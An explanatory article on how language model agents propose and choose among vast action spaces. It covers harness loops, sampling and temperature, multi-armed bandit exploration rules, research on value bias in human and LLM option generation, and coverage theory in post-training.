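# How language model agents choose among very many possible actions, and why they explore too little

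## Agents, action spaces and the exploration problem

A language model agent uses a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text, to choose actions such as running a command, searching the web, sending a message or buying a plane ticket. At almost every step, the agent has far more possible actions than it could compare, so it comes up with a few options and takes one. The exploration problem is how much effort to spend on options of unknown worth when one that looks good is already available. An agent that explores too little settles early and never learns that a better option was available, while one that explores too much wastes time and money on bad options. Statisticians have worked on this trade-off since the 1930s, when the question was how to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials. Language model agents face an added difficulty because usually nobody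 gives them a list of their options.

### The model, the harness and the loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a university textbook, defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and use that feedback to adapt. It describes a language model agent as a model plus a harness. The model only produces text, so the harness is the software that shows it tools and observations and carries out its actions. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide the work in the same way in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, where the model proposes actions and the harness determines what the model sees and which actions it may take.

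Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each tool. If the model's response contains a tool call, such as a request to print a file, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

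Harnesses differ greatly in how many tools they offer. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering* (2026). The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools. But even one tool can allow a very large number of actions, since a command line will run nearly any program the model can write.

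### How probabilities over text become a choice

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats an agent's action as exactly such a string of tokens, to which the environment reacts only once the string is complete. For a tool call, *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) multiplies the probability of the tool by the probability of each argument:

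$$P(\text{call}) = P(\text{tool}) \times \prod_j P(\text{argument}_j \mid \text{tool, earlier arguments})$$

Every term also depends on the history so far. If a model gives its search tool a probability of 0.8 and, within that tool, gives one particular query 0.05, then that search has a probability of 0.04. This procedure doesn't require the system to work out a value for each action and choose the highest. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent's policy as the probability of each possible action in a given situation. The policy here is implicit in the token probabilities, and it changes when the prompt, the tools or the harness change.

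Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. It raises each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature is a weak way to increase exploration. If one token is nearly certain, another with a one-in-a-million chance rises only to about one in a thousand at a temperature of 2. Much of the added variety may also be in the wording, while the action stays the same.

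Developers are also losing the ability to set temperature. Some of the newest reasoning models return an error when a developer sends a temperature, and others silently ignore it, according to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, from the documentation of the web programming framework Nette. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on Claude Sonnet 5. Developers set a level of reasoning effort instead. Results about temperature from older models therefore don't translate directly into advice for current ones.

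Written reasoning probably matters more. Many agents write out a train of thought before they act, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalizes this as two draws: first a reasoning trace, then an action that depends on the trace. The overall probability of an action is then a sum over all the traces that might have come before it:

$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{trace}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{trace})$$

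Once an agent has concluded in its reasoning trace that it should run the tests, it almost always issues the command that runs them. An action that fits none of the likely traces has almost no chance of being chosen, regardless of the randomness in sampling the action itself.

### Counting the actions

The action space is the set of all actions an agent could take at a given step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into free text, which doesn't change the outside world, and actions that fetch information or change something. An example from Anthropic shows the difference. A flight-booking agent can end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

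With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible strings of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only 20 tokens make sense at each position, 20<sup>10</sup> strings remain, or about ten trillion. Bolin's walkthrough includes a weather forecast tool that takes a latitude and a longitude. To the nearest hundredth of a degree, that tool allows about 648 million different calls. Agents can also work a screen directly. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has 14 tools for desktop actions, and a single click can land on any of about two million pixels on an ordinary high-definition display. An agent that sends email can write any text to any address. A shopping agent facing 50 sellers with 1,000 products each has 50,000 possible purchases before it considers quantity or delivery.

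These counts overstate the number of real alternatives, because clicking any pixel of a button does the same thing and many commands are equivalent. But combining actions into sequences increases the number again. Zhang and colleagues let one action consist of several smaller ones, and twenty sensible options at each of ten steps give about ten trillion possible plans.

### Proposing and choosing

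So the agent first forms a candidate set, the few options that it compares, and then chooses from it. (Psychologists who study which options come to mind use the term "consideration set".) These two steps need not be visible. Sometimes a model lists three approaches in its reasoning and argues for one, but sometimes it writes a command straight away, and then the candidate set has one member.

Exploration can fail when the agent proposes candidate actions or when it chooses among them. The probability that it takes the best action is the probability that it proposes that action, times the probability that it then chooses it. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.9, so the agent takes the best action 27% of the time. Always choosing correctly among the candidates would raise that only to 30%, while doubling the chance of proposing the best action would raise it to 54%. If the two probabilities were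 reversed, even always proposing the best action would raise the total only to 30%.

### The bandit problem

Most of the mathematics of exploration concerns choice among a given set of options. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler in front of several slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) starts from a version with *K* options, or arms, and *T* rounds. In each round the player chooses one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution, but never sees what rewards the other arms would have given. Trying an arm to learn about it is exploration, and using the arm that looks best so far is exploitation.

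The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start. Write μ(*a*) for the average reward of arm *a*, μ* for the highest of these averages, and *a<sub>t</sub>* for the arm that the player chooses in round *t*. Then

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the player keeps losing at the same rate and has in effect stopped learning. Under a good rule, regret grows more slowly than *T*.

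The greedy rule always takes the arm with the best average so far and never explores on purpose. A common fix is to pick an arm at random in a small share of rounds, but this is as likely to pick an arm that is almost certainly bad as one about which little is known.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty. After trying each arm once, it takes the arm with the largest value of

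$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}}$$

where the first term is the arm's average reward so far and *n*(*a*) is the number of times the player has tried it. An arm can score high because it has paid well or because the player has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to choose it. A bad arm loses its bonus as the trials accumulate. For arms with fixed averages, regret under UCB grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

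Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after the statistician who proposed it in 1933, chooses arms partly at random. The player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward and updates it after every result. To choose, the player draws one value from each arm's distribution and takes the arm with the highest draw. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a player who has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. A greedy player takes the first arm and will probably never switch. Posterior sampling takes the first arm with probability 0.82, the second almost never, and the third with probability 0.18, which is the probability that the third arm is the best.

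### Two arms, one unlucky start

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and another does so with probability 0.6, both give 0 otherwise, and a greedy agent tries each once. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, only the worse arm gives a reward. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 however many times it later fails, because it has already had one success. The agent therefore never tries the better arm again, and for the rest of the task it receives on average 0.1 less reward per round than the better arm would give.

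The 20% is a minimum, because a greedy agent can also get stuck on the worse arm when neither arm gives a reward at first, which also happens with probability 0.20. If the agent breaks ties at random, it then settles on whichever arm gives a reward first, and in 45% of those cases that is the worse one. These two kinds of bad start alone bring the chance of getting stuck to about 29%.

In a run of 1,000 rounds, UCB recovers from the original unlucky start by round four. An arm tried once gets a bonus of about 3.7, so the worse arm scores 4.7 and the better one 3.7, and UCB chooses the worse arm in round three. That second trial cuts the worse arm's bonus to 2.6. Its score then falls below 3.7 whether or not the trial gives a reward, so UCB returns to the better arm. Posterior sampling with a uniform prior on each arm has a one in six chance of choosing the better arm in round three, and it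 still has a chance of choosing that arm in every later round.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, call this kind of two-arm case the classic argument against the greedy rule. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that the problem persists even with many initial trials per arm, although a good arm is very unlikely to fail ten times running. The greedy rule still all but abandons the better of two arms with a probability that scales with the gap between their averages. Modest optimism about uncertain arms doesn't remove the problem either, which is why the bonus in UCB has to be so large.

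The greedy rule is still reasonable in some settings. Distinguishing an arm with a mean reward of 0.5 from one with a mean reward of 0.6 takes on the order of 100 trials of each. In a task of 20 rounds, an agent stuck on the worse arm loses two units of reward on average, and it could not have reliably identified the better arm in that time. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) reports simulations and proofs in which the greedy rule does well because there are very many arms. When an arm's average reward falls, the rule switches to another that has done well so far, and if good arms are plentiful, it soon finds one. A variant that first draws a random subset of the arms and is greedy within it also performs well.

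That variant resembles an agent with a candidate set, except that a language model does not draw its candidates at random. UCB, by contrast, begins by trying every arm, which is infeasible with ten trillion of them. For such cases, Slivkins mentions the more modest goal of ignoring the best few percent of arms and competing with the best of the rest. An agent that drew 59 options at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 5%. That guarantee does not hold for a model whose proposals cluster around a few familiar ideas. Bandit experiments on language models, such as those in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), supply the list of arms, so they test only how the model chooses from it.

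### Two senses of preferring high-value options

"The agent prefers high-value options" can describe two different habits. One is favoring options with high believed value, meaning how good an option seems to the model before anyone tries it. This habit mostly affects which options enter the candidate set. The other is greediness, which means sticking with the best result so far while other options remain untried. An agent can have either habit without the other. It might propose only plans that seem ideal and then test them all carefully, or propose a wide mix and commit to the first that works.

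The two also interact, sometimes helpfully. Russo and colleagues simulate a greedy player with three arms that pay 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on average, where the player initially expects 0.5 from each. If the worst arm pays on its first two trials, the player tends to stay with it, because its estimate for that arm settles near 0.7 while it still expects only 0.5 from the untried arms. If the player had initially expected 0.95 from every arm, its estimate for the worst arm would eventually fall below 0.95, and it would switch to an untried one. Even a greedy agent therefore explores when it has high expectations of every untried option, but it settles sooner when it expects much from one attractive option and little from the rest.

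## How a model proposes options: the pull toward the ideal

An agent that invents its own options can choose well only if some of them are good. Psychologists first studied this problem in people, and found that what comes to mind is a mix of what is common and what is good. Several language models show a similar mix. Their proposals shift from what is statistically typical toward what the model treats as ideal, which researchers call value bias. The evidence for it is fairly strong in one artificial setting and weaker elsewhere, and nearly all of it concerns numbers rather than actions.

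### What comes to mind for people

*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For 29 of the 40 quantities, the first number was on the ideal side of the average; chance would produce about 20. For television, people put the average at about 3.4 hours and the ideal at 1.6, and the first number averaged 2.9. The average mattered more than the ideal. When the average was 10% higher, the first number was about 8% higher, while a 10% higher ideal added about 2%.

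The same researchers then invented a hobby, "flubbing", to control what people knew about it. They showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Half the participants read that more flubbing was healthier, and the other half that anything beyond a few minutes was risky. The first number that came to mind afterwards averaged 60 minutes in the healthy version and 34 in the risky one. Participants' estimates of the average were much closer, at 49 and 41.

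Bear and colleagues compared two explanations. In one, an amount can come to mind because it is common or because it is good. In the other, its chance of coming to mind depends on how common it is multiplied by how good it is, so it has to be both. The second explanation fitted the answers far better. People are therefore unlikely to think of an excellent option they have hardly ever seen, which is a problem when the best option is unusual.

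To check whether any extra label would have the same effect as a health grade, the researchers ran a control with 101 people, some of whom saw the altitude at which each person flubbed instead of a grade. The first number averaged 41 with altitudes and 35 with health labels, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). In 2020 they published a larger version with 1,200 participants and an extra condition in which a middling amount was the healthiest. In that condition, the first number and the estimated average did not diverge.

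Phillips, Morris and Cushman argued in a 2019 review that this mixture of likelihood and value helps people narrow down a vast number of possibilities. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested a specific mechanism in nine experiments with 3,972 people. They distinguish cached values, which are general estimates built up over many occasions (such as "steak is good"), from context-specific values, which take account of the present situation (tonight's guest may be a vegetarian). They propose that people use cached values, which take very little effort to look up, to produce a few candidates, and then work out context-specific values for those candidates alone.

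A simulation shows why this can be efficient. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up an action's cached value, or how good it has generally been, takes no time. Evaluating an action in context takes one unit, and carrying it out takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action has time for only one excellent choice, while an agent that relies on cached values alone can make 41 less good ones. As long as cached values were an imperfect guide, the agent earned the highest total reward by evaluating 2 to 12 candidate actions for each choice. Candidates selected by cached value also did much better than random ones, even when the correlation between cached and context-specific values was only 0.25.

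To separate the two kinds of value in people, Morris and colleagues created situations where the usual favorites were a poor fit. In one, participants imagined choosing dinner after dental surgery that ruled out seeds, moist food and anything chewy. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for how much the person generally liked them, but only 49% for how well they suited the restrictions. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. People typically remembered considering two to four options.

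A stricter test used the months of the year. Participants first learned how many points each month was worth, with the values assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, so the points were irrelevant. Months with more points still came to mind more often, although the effect was small. After a month came to mind, its points had no detectable influence on whether the person chose it.

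People tend to eat what they like, so familiarity could also explain which foods come to mind. In a repeat of the dental experiment, participants also rated how often they ate each food. General liking predicted what came to mind almost three times as strongly as frequency did.

Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes research by Tracey Mills that gives value a smaller role. Participants imagined having time to show just one zoo animal to children who were frightened of large animals. Large and dangerous animals still came to mind first, before participants settled on something cute. Mills's explanation is that relevance to the category comes before value. The result is evidence against a first step that uses value in the present situation, but not clearly against one that uses cached value, because large animals are what many people usually go to a zoo to see.

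### How lists of options unfold

When people list several options for an open-ended problem, they tend to start with good ones. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* reports three experiments that used language models to measure how similar in meaning each option was to the others. The first options were similar to one another and typically high in value, while later ones were less and less similar, and worse. For everyday problems of this kind, a person who stops after two or three ideas probably loses little.

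Dracheva and Phillips, in *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs*, compared such lists with lists from two older OpenAI models. GPT-3 often went back to kinds of option it had already listed, whereas people moved more steadily from one kind to the next. GPT-4 typically went back less often than people did and spent less time on each kind. This is evidence against the idea that a language model's options all resemble one another, at least when the list is long. Because the comparison measured similarity in meaning rather than quality, it leaves open whether GPT-4's best options came first, which matters a great deal for an agent that lists only two or three.

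### Measuring value bias

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) adapts the human experiments to language models. It proposes that a model's answer has a descriptive component, which reflects what is statistically usual, and a prescriptive component, which reflects an ideal. The paper still includes some of the weaker data from its first version, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024).

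For a concept *C*, such as hours of television a day, they obtain three numbers from the model in separate conversations. *A*(*C*) is the model's answer for the average amount and *I*(*C*) is its answer for the ideal amount. *S*(*C*), the sample, is the first number it gives when the prompt requests a spontaneous answer. The shift is then

$$\alpha = (A - S) \times \text{sign}(A - I)$$

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between average and ideal gives a normalized shift, which is 0 for a sample at the average and 1 for a sample at the ideal. These are some of GPT-4's answers, with the shifts worked out from them:

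| Concept | Average | Ideal | Sample | α | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Lies told in a week | 8.46 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.96 | 0.59 |
| Cups of coffee a day | 1.85 | 2.8 | 2.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 7.45 | 8.4 | 4.55 | −2.90 | −3.05 |
| Calories a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 2,396.3 | 5.99 |

The main test counts only how often α is positive. The television question, where the sample barely moves toward the ideal, therefore counts as much as the question about lies, where it moves more than halfway. The calorie answer also counts, although 3.7 calories a day is too few to survive on.

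### The glubbing experiment

The best evidence comes from another invented hobby, "glubbing". Because the word is new, the model can't have learned an average or an ideal for it in training. The prompt gives the hours that 100 people spend glubbing, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45, and a grade for each amount. One version gives higher amounts better grades and describes health benefits. Another gives lower amounts better grades and warns of health risks. In the control, amounts near the middle get the best grades.

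GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 when high was good, 36.5 when low was good and 44.95 in the control. When asked for the average, it answered close to 45 in all three conditions, so it could locate the center of the distribution even when its samples shifted away from it. In the first version of the study, random grades produced no significant shift. The effect also appeared with ten other made-up words, and with stories in which glubbing affected fitness, sleep, creativity or social skills.

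Samples moved down by 8.5 hours when low was good but up by only 1.7 when high was good. Differences between the prompts may account for part of this gap. In the low-is-good prompt, glubbing is safe for "a few minutes every week", which by itself suggests a small number, while the high-is-good prompt gives no such amount. In the two prompts that Sivaprasad and colleagues print in full, the hundred example amounts average about 44 hours when high is good and 42 when low is good. If every run used those lists, around three hours of the larger shift was already present in the examples.

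In other conditions the imbalance reverses. With examples that averaged 445 hours, GPT-4's samples averaged 489 when high was good and 442 when low was good, so nearly all of the shift was upward. Two Mistral models gave samples about nine hours above the examples' average when high was good, but neither gave samples below it when low was good. Samples from one of the two, Mixtral 8x7b, were nearly two hours above the average in that case, away from the ideal. In most of these tests, samples shift toward the better-graded numbers, but the size of the shift in one task poorly predicts its size in another.

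For exploration, the spread of the samples may matter more than their average. The amounts in the printed high-is-good prompt run from 16 to 82, with a standard deviation of about 14. For GPT-3.5's samples it was only 4 to 6, depending on the condition, so most of the range would rarely come up even over many requests. Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, spread its samples more widely than the examples. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, tested language models as samplers more generally and concluded that they fall short of expectations. Some of the apparent preference for the ideal could therefore be inaccuracy in reproducing a distribution, although inaccuracy alone wouldn't make the samples follow the grades.

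### Instructions that failed to remove the pull

Sivaprasad and colleagues asked for a number in ten ways, including prompts for a "representative" one. The samples shifted toward the ideal with all ten wordings, but the size of the shift varied, from 1.3 to 5.9 hours downward and from 1.5 to 2.8 hours upward.

They then added explicit warnings. When high was good, they told GPT-4 not to sample higher than the likely values, but its samples still averaged 2.5 hours above its reported average, compared with 2.3 hours for the same request without the warning. When low was good, they told it not to sample lower than the likely values, and the downward shift was 4.3 hours, compared with 1.8 without the warning. These are single comparisons, so they don't establish that warnings increase the shift, but the warnings clearly didn't eliminate it.

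Adults can set the ideal aside when a task calls for it. Kominsky and Knobe told people whether a longer or shorter version of a fictional tool worked better. When asked to predict a random draw, adults ignored this information, but children did not. GPT-4 resembled the children. Even when told to make sure the number followed the distribution, it produced samples that averaged 47.8 when high values were good and 42.9 when low values were.

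Using a model as a critic didn't help either. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked a model to rate how likely each number was to belong to the distribution. It gave better ratings to higher numbers when high was good (a correlation of 0.22) and to lower numbers when low was good (−0.65), so it shared the bias it needed to detect. An unbiased critic did better, but building one requires knowing the bias in advance. An agent that reviews its own candidates could likewise overrate the options that came up too easily.

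### Five hundred real concepts

With real concepts, the ideals have to come from the model's training. Sivaprasad and colleagues obtained an average, an ideal and a sample for each of 500 concepts from ten domains, including health, personal finance and international relations. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of 444 concepts, or 68%, where chance would give 50%.

They also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that have had instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. For Meta's Llama-3-70b, 72.6% of samples were on the ideal side in the base version and 77.7% in the tuned one. Most of the pull therefore existed before instruction tuning, which added about five percentage points. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the project's web page, reports that across 15 models the pull increases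 with both model size and tuning. GPT-4 appears to be an exception to the size trend, since it is probably larger than Llama-3-70b but had a lower share than either version. The page lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

Counting directions has a serious weakness, though, which is easiest to see in an earlier test with the 40 quantities from the human study. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side for 24 of the 36 quantities that gave consistent results (p = 0.033), but many of its samples make no sense. Besides 3.7 calories a day, it gave 3.2 hours of sleep a night and 3.6 glances at a phone a day. At a temperature of zero, 30 of its 40 samples were exactly 3, and all 40 were between 2 and 4. The prompt had asked for the first number that came to mind, and GPT-4 seems to have given a typical spontaneous number with little regard to the quantity.

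A program that answered 3 to every question would have scored 26 out of 36, two more than GPT-4, with a p-value of about 0.006. GPT-4 put the ideal below the average for 30 of the 36 concepts, and at zero for 19, so almost any small number counts as a shift toward the ideal. The 500-concept test would have the same problem to the extent that GPT-4 gave small numbers there too, and we can't tell from a count of directions whether it did. The glubbing experiment doesn't have this problem, because its samples were mostly near 45 and moved in both directions.

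Sivaprasad and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.02 between GPT-4's normalized shifts and people's, and they conclude that its values don't match human ones. That correlation rests on the same 36 concepts and the same samples, including the 3.7 calories. Normalization is also a problem, because GPT-4 put the average number of car washes a year at 12.02 and the ideal at 12, which gives its sample of 3.34 a normalized shift of 434. Nearly all the other concepts have shifts between −15 and 6. Unless the researchers left it out, that one value could largely determine the correlation, so the correlation is not good evidence that GPT-4's values match human ones or that they don't.

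There is better evidence that the ideals themselves differ. People gave an ideal of zero for only one of these quantities. For example, their average ideal for the share of high school students who drink underage was about 14%, while GPT-4's was zero. A model that treats zero as the only acceptable level of something bad has stricter ideals than most people report, but its proposals aren't necessarily further from the average than people's are.

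### Typical examples that are unusually good

One experiment used descriptions instead of numbers, so it is a little closer to the options an agent might propose. GPT-4 rated six descriptions of each of eight things, including teachers, hospitals and cars. It rated how average each description was, how ideal it was, and how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example it was. In the first version of the study, the combined example rating differed from the averageness rating in the direction of the ideal rating for 39 of 46 descriptions.

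A 25-year-old high school teacher who captivates every class and inspires all her students scored 1 out of 7 for being average, 7 for being ideal and 6.5 for being prototypical. An uninspiring teacher who basically knows the material scored higher for being average, at 4.5, but lower for being prototypical, also at 4.5. A model that tends to treat ideal cases as prototypical may offer an unusually good case when a user wants a typical one.

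An ideal example could still score low as a prototype if it was rare. A pristine hospital with mountain views and a spa scored 7 for being ideal, 0.5 for being average and 2.5 for being prototypical. The word "good" in one of the three example questions invites a judgment of quality, and it raised the combined rating in some cases. A car that runs on vegetable oil and solar power scored 6.5 as a good example of a car but 1.5 as a prototypical one. GPT-4 rated descriptions that people had written, so the experiment doesn't show which teachers or hospitals it would propose itself.

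### Estimated discharge times

Sivaprasad and colleagues used a medical example to show how value bias could do harm. GPT-4 played a doctor who estimates from a list of symptoms how many weeks a patient needs before discharge. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate differed from its own figure for the average in the direction of the ideal. The ideal was usually a shorter stay, so a hospital relying on such a system might send patients home too early.

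At least 16 of these 26 shifts were half a week or less. For chest pain with fatigue, for example, GPT-4 gave 12.5 weeks as the average, 12 as the ideal and 12 as its estimate. In seven cases the average ended in a half and the estimate was the whole number just below it. Rounding could explain these as easily as a pull toward the ideal. In four other cases the ideal was longer than the average and the estimate moved up, which fits the theory but would keep patients in the hospital longer.

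Some of the shifts were also large. For a set of symptoms that included painful urination, GPT-4 gave an average recovery time of 4.5 weeks and an ideal of 2.5, and its estimate was also 2.5. But for thirst, frequent urination, fatigue and blurred vision, it gave an average of 9.5 weeks and an ideal of 4, and its estimate moved away from the ideal, to 12. The averages came from GPT-4, not from hospital records. An estimate below GPT-4's average could be closer to the true recovery time or further from it, so we can't tell from these figures how many patients would leave too soon.

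### From first numbers to an agent's actions

A pull toward the ideal could matter even for systems that deliberate carefully, because deliberation has to start from a set of options. Sivaprasad and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network narrows down the moves before a search compares them. Similarly, Morris and colleagues' dental patients chose sensibly among the foods that came to mind, but they could not choose a suitable dish they had never thought of.

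Value bias might also make agents explore too little. In the abstract of a later talk, Sivaprasad says that the shift toward idealized options "can potentially explain" why language models are greedy explorers. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments on value bias measures greediness. They don't give a model feedback on its choices or a chance to return to an option it passed over.

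Bandit experiments count against the conjecture in its simplest form. They supply all the arms, so a bias that affects only proposals can't explain why a model abandons an arm after one bad result. Value bias could explain that only if it also distorts how the model judges options it has been given. The biased critic is a hint that it might, but that critic was rating whether numbers belonged to a distribution, not deciding whether to try an uncertain option again. The conjecture is more plausible for open-ended tasks, where an agent has to think of a less obvious approach before it can test it.

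The bias is also harder to measure for actions than for numbers. Possible repairs to a program, unlike hours of glubbing, don't lie on a line with a known average and a better and a worse direction. To test for value bias there, a researcher would need to know how common each repair is, how highly the model rates it and how often the model proposes it, and then check whether highly rated repairs come up more often than their frequency alone would predict. The researcher would also need to know which repairs work, because if the model's ratings are accurate, a pull toward highly rated repairs saves time, as cached values did in Morris and colleagues' simulation.

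The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured shifts may not hold for models in use in late 2026. Most of the experiments also used prompts that requested a spontaneous number, and some of these prompts explicitly ruled out deliberation. Many current agents instead write a reasoning trace before they act. A trace could weaken the pull by giving the model room to list less obvious options and check them against the situation. It could also preserve the pull, because the first approach the model writes down may be one that seems ideal.

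## When prior knowledge about actions helps the search and when it blocks it

Value bias saves an agent time when the options the model rates highly are in fact good, and it hinders the search when the best option is one the model rates poorly. The possible benefit and the possible harm both depend on how strongly the agent's proposals favor highly rated options, and they differ greatly in size.

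### Proposals tilted toward believed value

Write *p*(*a*) for the probability that a model would propose action *a* if it went only by how common the action is, and *v*(*a*) for the action's believed value. A simple way to describe a value-biased agent is to multiply the two influences:

$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\beta v(b)}}$$

β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0, the agent proposes actions in proportion to how common they are. As β grows, it concentrates its proposals on the actions it believes have the highest value. If the agent draws its proposals independently, it needs 1/*q*(*a*) draws on average to propose action *a*.

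Suppose there are 1,000 equally common actions, exactly one is best, and the model favors ten, giving each *w* times the weight of an ordinary action. The best action takes an average of 10 + 990/*w* draws to appear if it is among the ten, and 10*w* + 990 if it isn't.

| Weight of a favored action | Draws if the best action is favored | Draws if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tilt) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
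| 100 | about 20 | 1,990 |
| 10,000 | about 10 | about 101,000 |

A weight of 100 is a good choice. It saves 980 draws when the belief is right and adds 990 when it is wrong. Raising the weight to 10,000 saves only ten more draws when the belief is right, because the probability is still split among the ten favored actions, but it adds about 99,000 more when the belief is wrong. The weight is also easy to set too high, because doubling β squares it.

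The best weight depends on how reliable the beliefs are. If the favored ten include the best action with probability *c*, the expected number of draws is lowest at

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{99\,c}{1-c}}$$

That gives a weight of about 30 if the beliefs are right 90% of the time and about 100 if they are right 99% of the time. A weight of 10,000 would be best only if the beliefs were wrong about once in a million cases.

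These figures assume that the agent forgets what it has already proposed. An agent that never repeated itself would run out of favorites after ten proposals, however strongly it preferred them, and would find an unfavored best action after about 505 proposals on average. Overconfidence therefore slows the search most when proposals are independent, as when a harness starts many attempts at the same task in parallel, or when an agent keeps proposing slight variations on its favorites.

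### Coverage of good answers by a base model

Theorists of post-training study the same quantity under the name of coverage, meaning how readily a model produces good responses before training on a task begins. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as

$$C = E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where π(*Y\*<sub>x</sub>* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers prompt *x* with one of the best possible responses, and the average runs over all prompts. Lower values are better. For a single prompt, *C* is just the expected number of draws, so the 20 and the 1,990 in the example above are both coverage values. Over many prompts, the hardest ones dominate. A model that solves one task in half its attempts and another in one attempt out of a thousand has a *C* of 501.

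Coverage determines how well an agent can do by brute force. Best-of-*N* sampling draws *N* responses, scores them all and keeps the best one. Huang and colleagues note that it misses the best response with probability at most *C*/*N*, so if *C* is 20, 400 draws guarantee a failure rate of 5% or less. This works only if something can score the responses, such as a set of tests for a program.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure that depends on the budget. Let π be the distribution of responses in the training data and π̂ the model's distribution. The coverage profile is

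$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

which is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least *N* times too rare. They prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-*N* sampling to succeed. The thousand actions show how sharply the profile can change. If the untilted distribution stands in for the data, a weight of 100 makes no action even half as likely as before, in the sense that every action keeps just over half its original probability or more. A weight of 10,000 leaves 99% of the actions about a hundred times too rare.

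Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a base model, can miss this problem because it measures how well the model predicts text on average, while the success of a search can depend on a few rare responses. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the models' average fit to the data kept improving while their coverage sometimes got worse. For large *N*, coverage was the better predictor of whether at least one of *N* attempts succeeded.

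They are still optimistic about pre-training because they prove that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage of the training data. But that helps an agent only if the data contain the actions it needs. Suppose an action occurs once in a thousand cases and happens to be missing from the data. A model that copies the observed frequencies never proposes that action but still covers 99.9% of cases. If the missing action is the best one for the task, the agent won't find it however many times it samples from the model.

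Post-training often maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is a tilted distribution, in which the original distribution is multiplied by an exponential of the reward. This is the formula above with actual reward in place of believed value. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the resources needed to reach that ideal. They measure coverage as the largest factor by which the ideal distribution raises the probability of any response.

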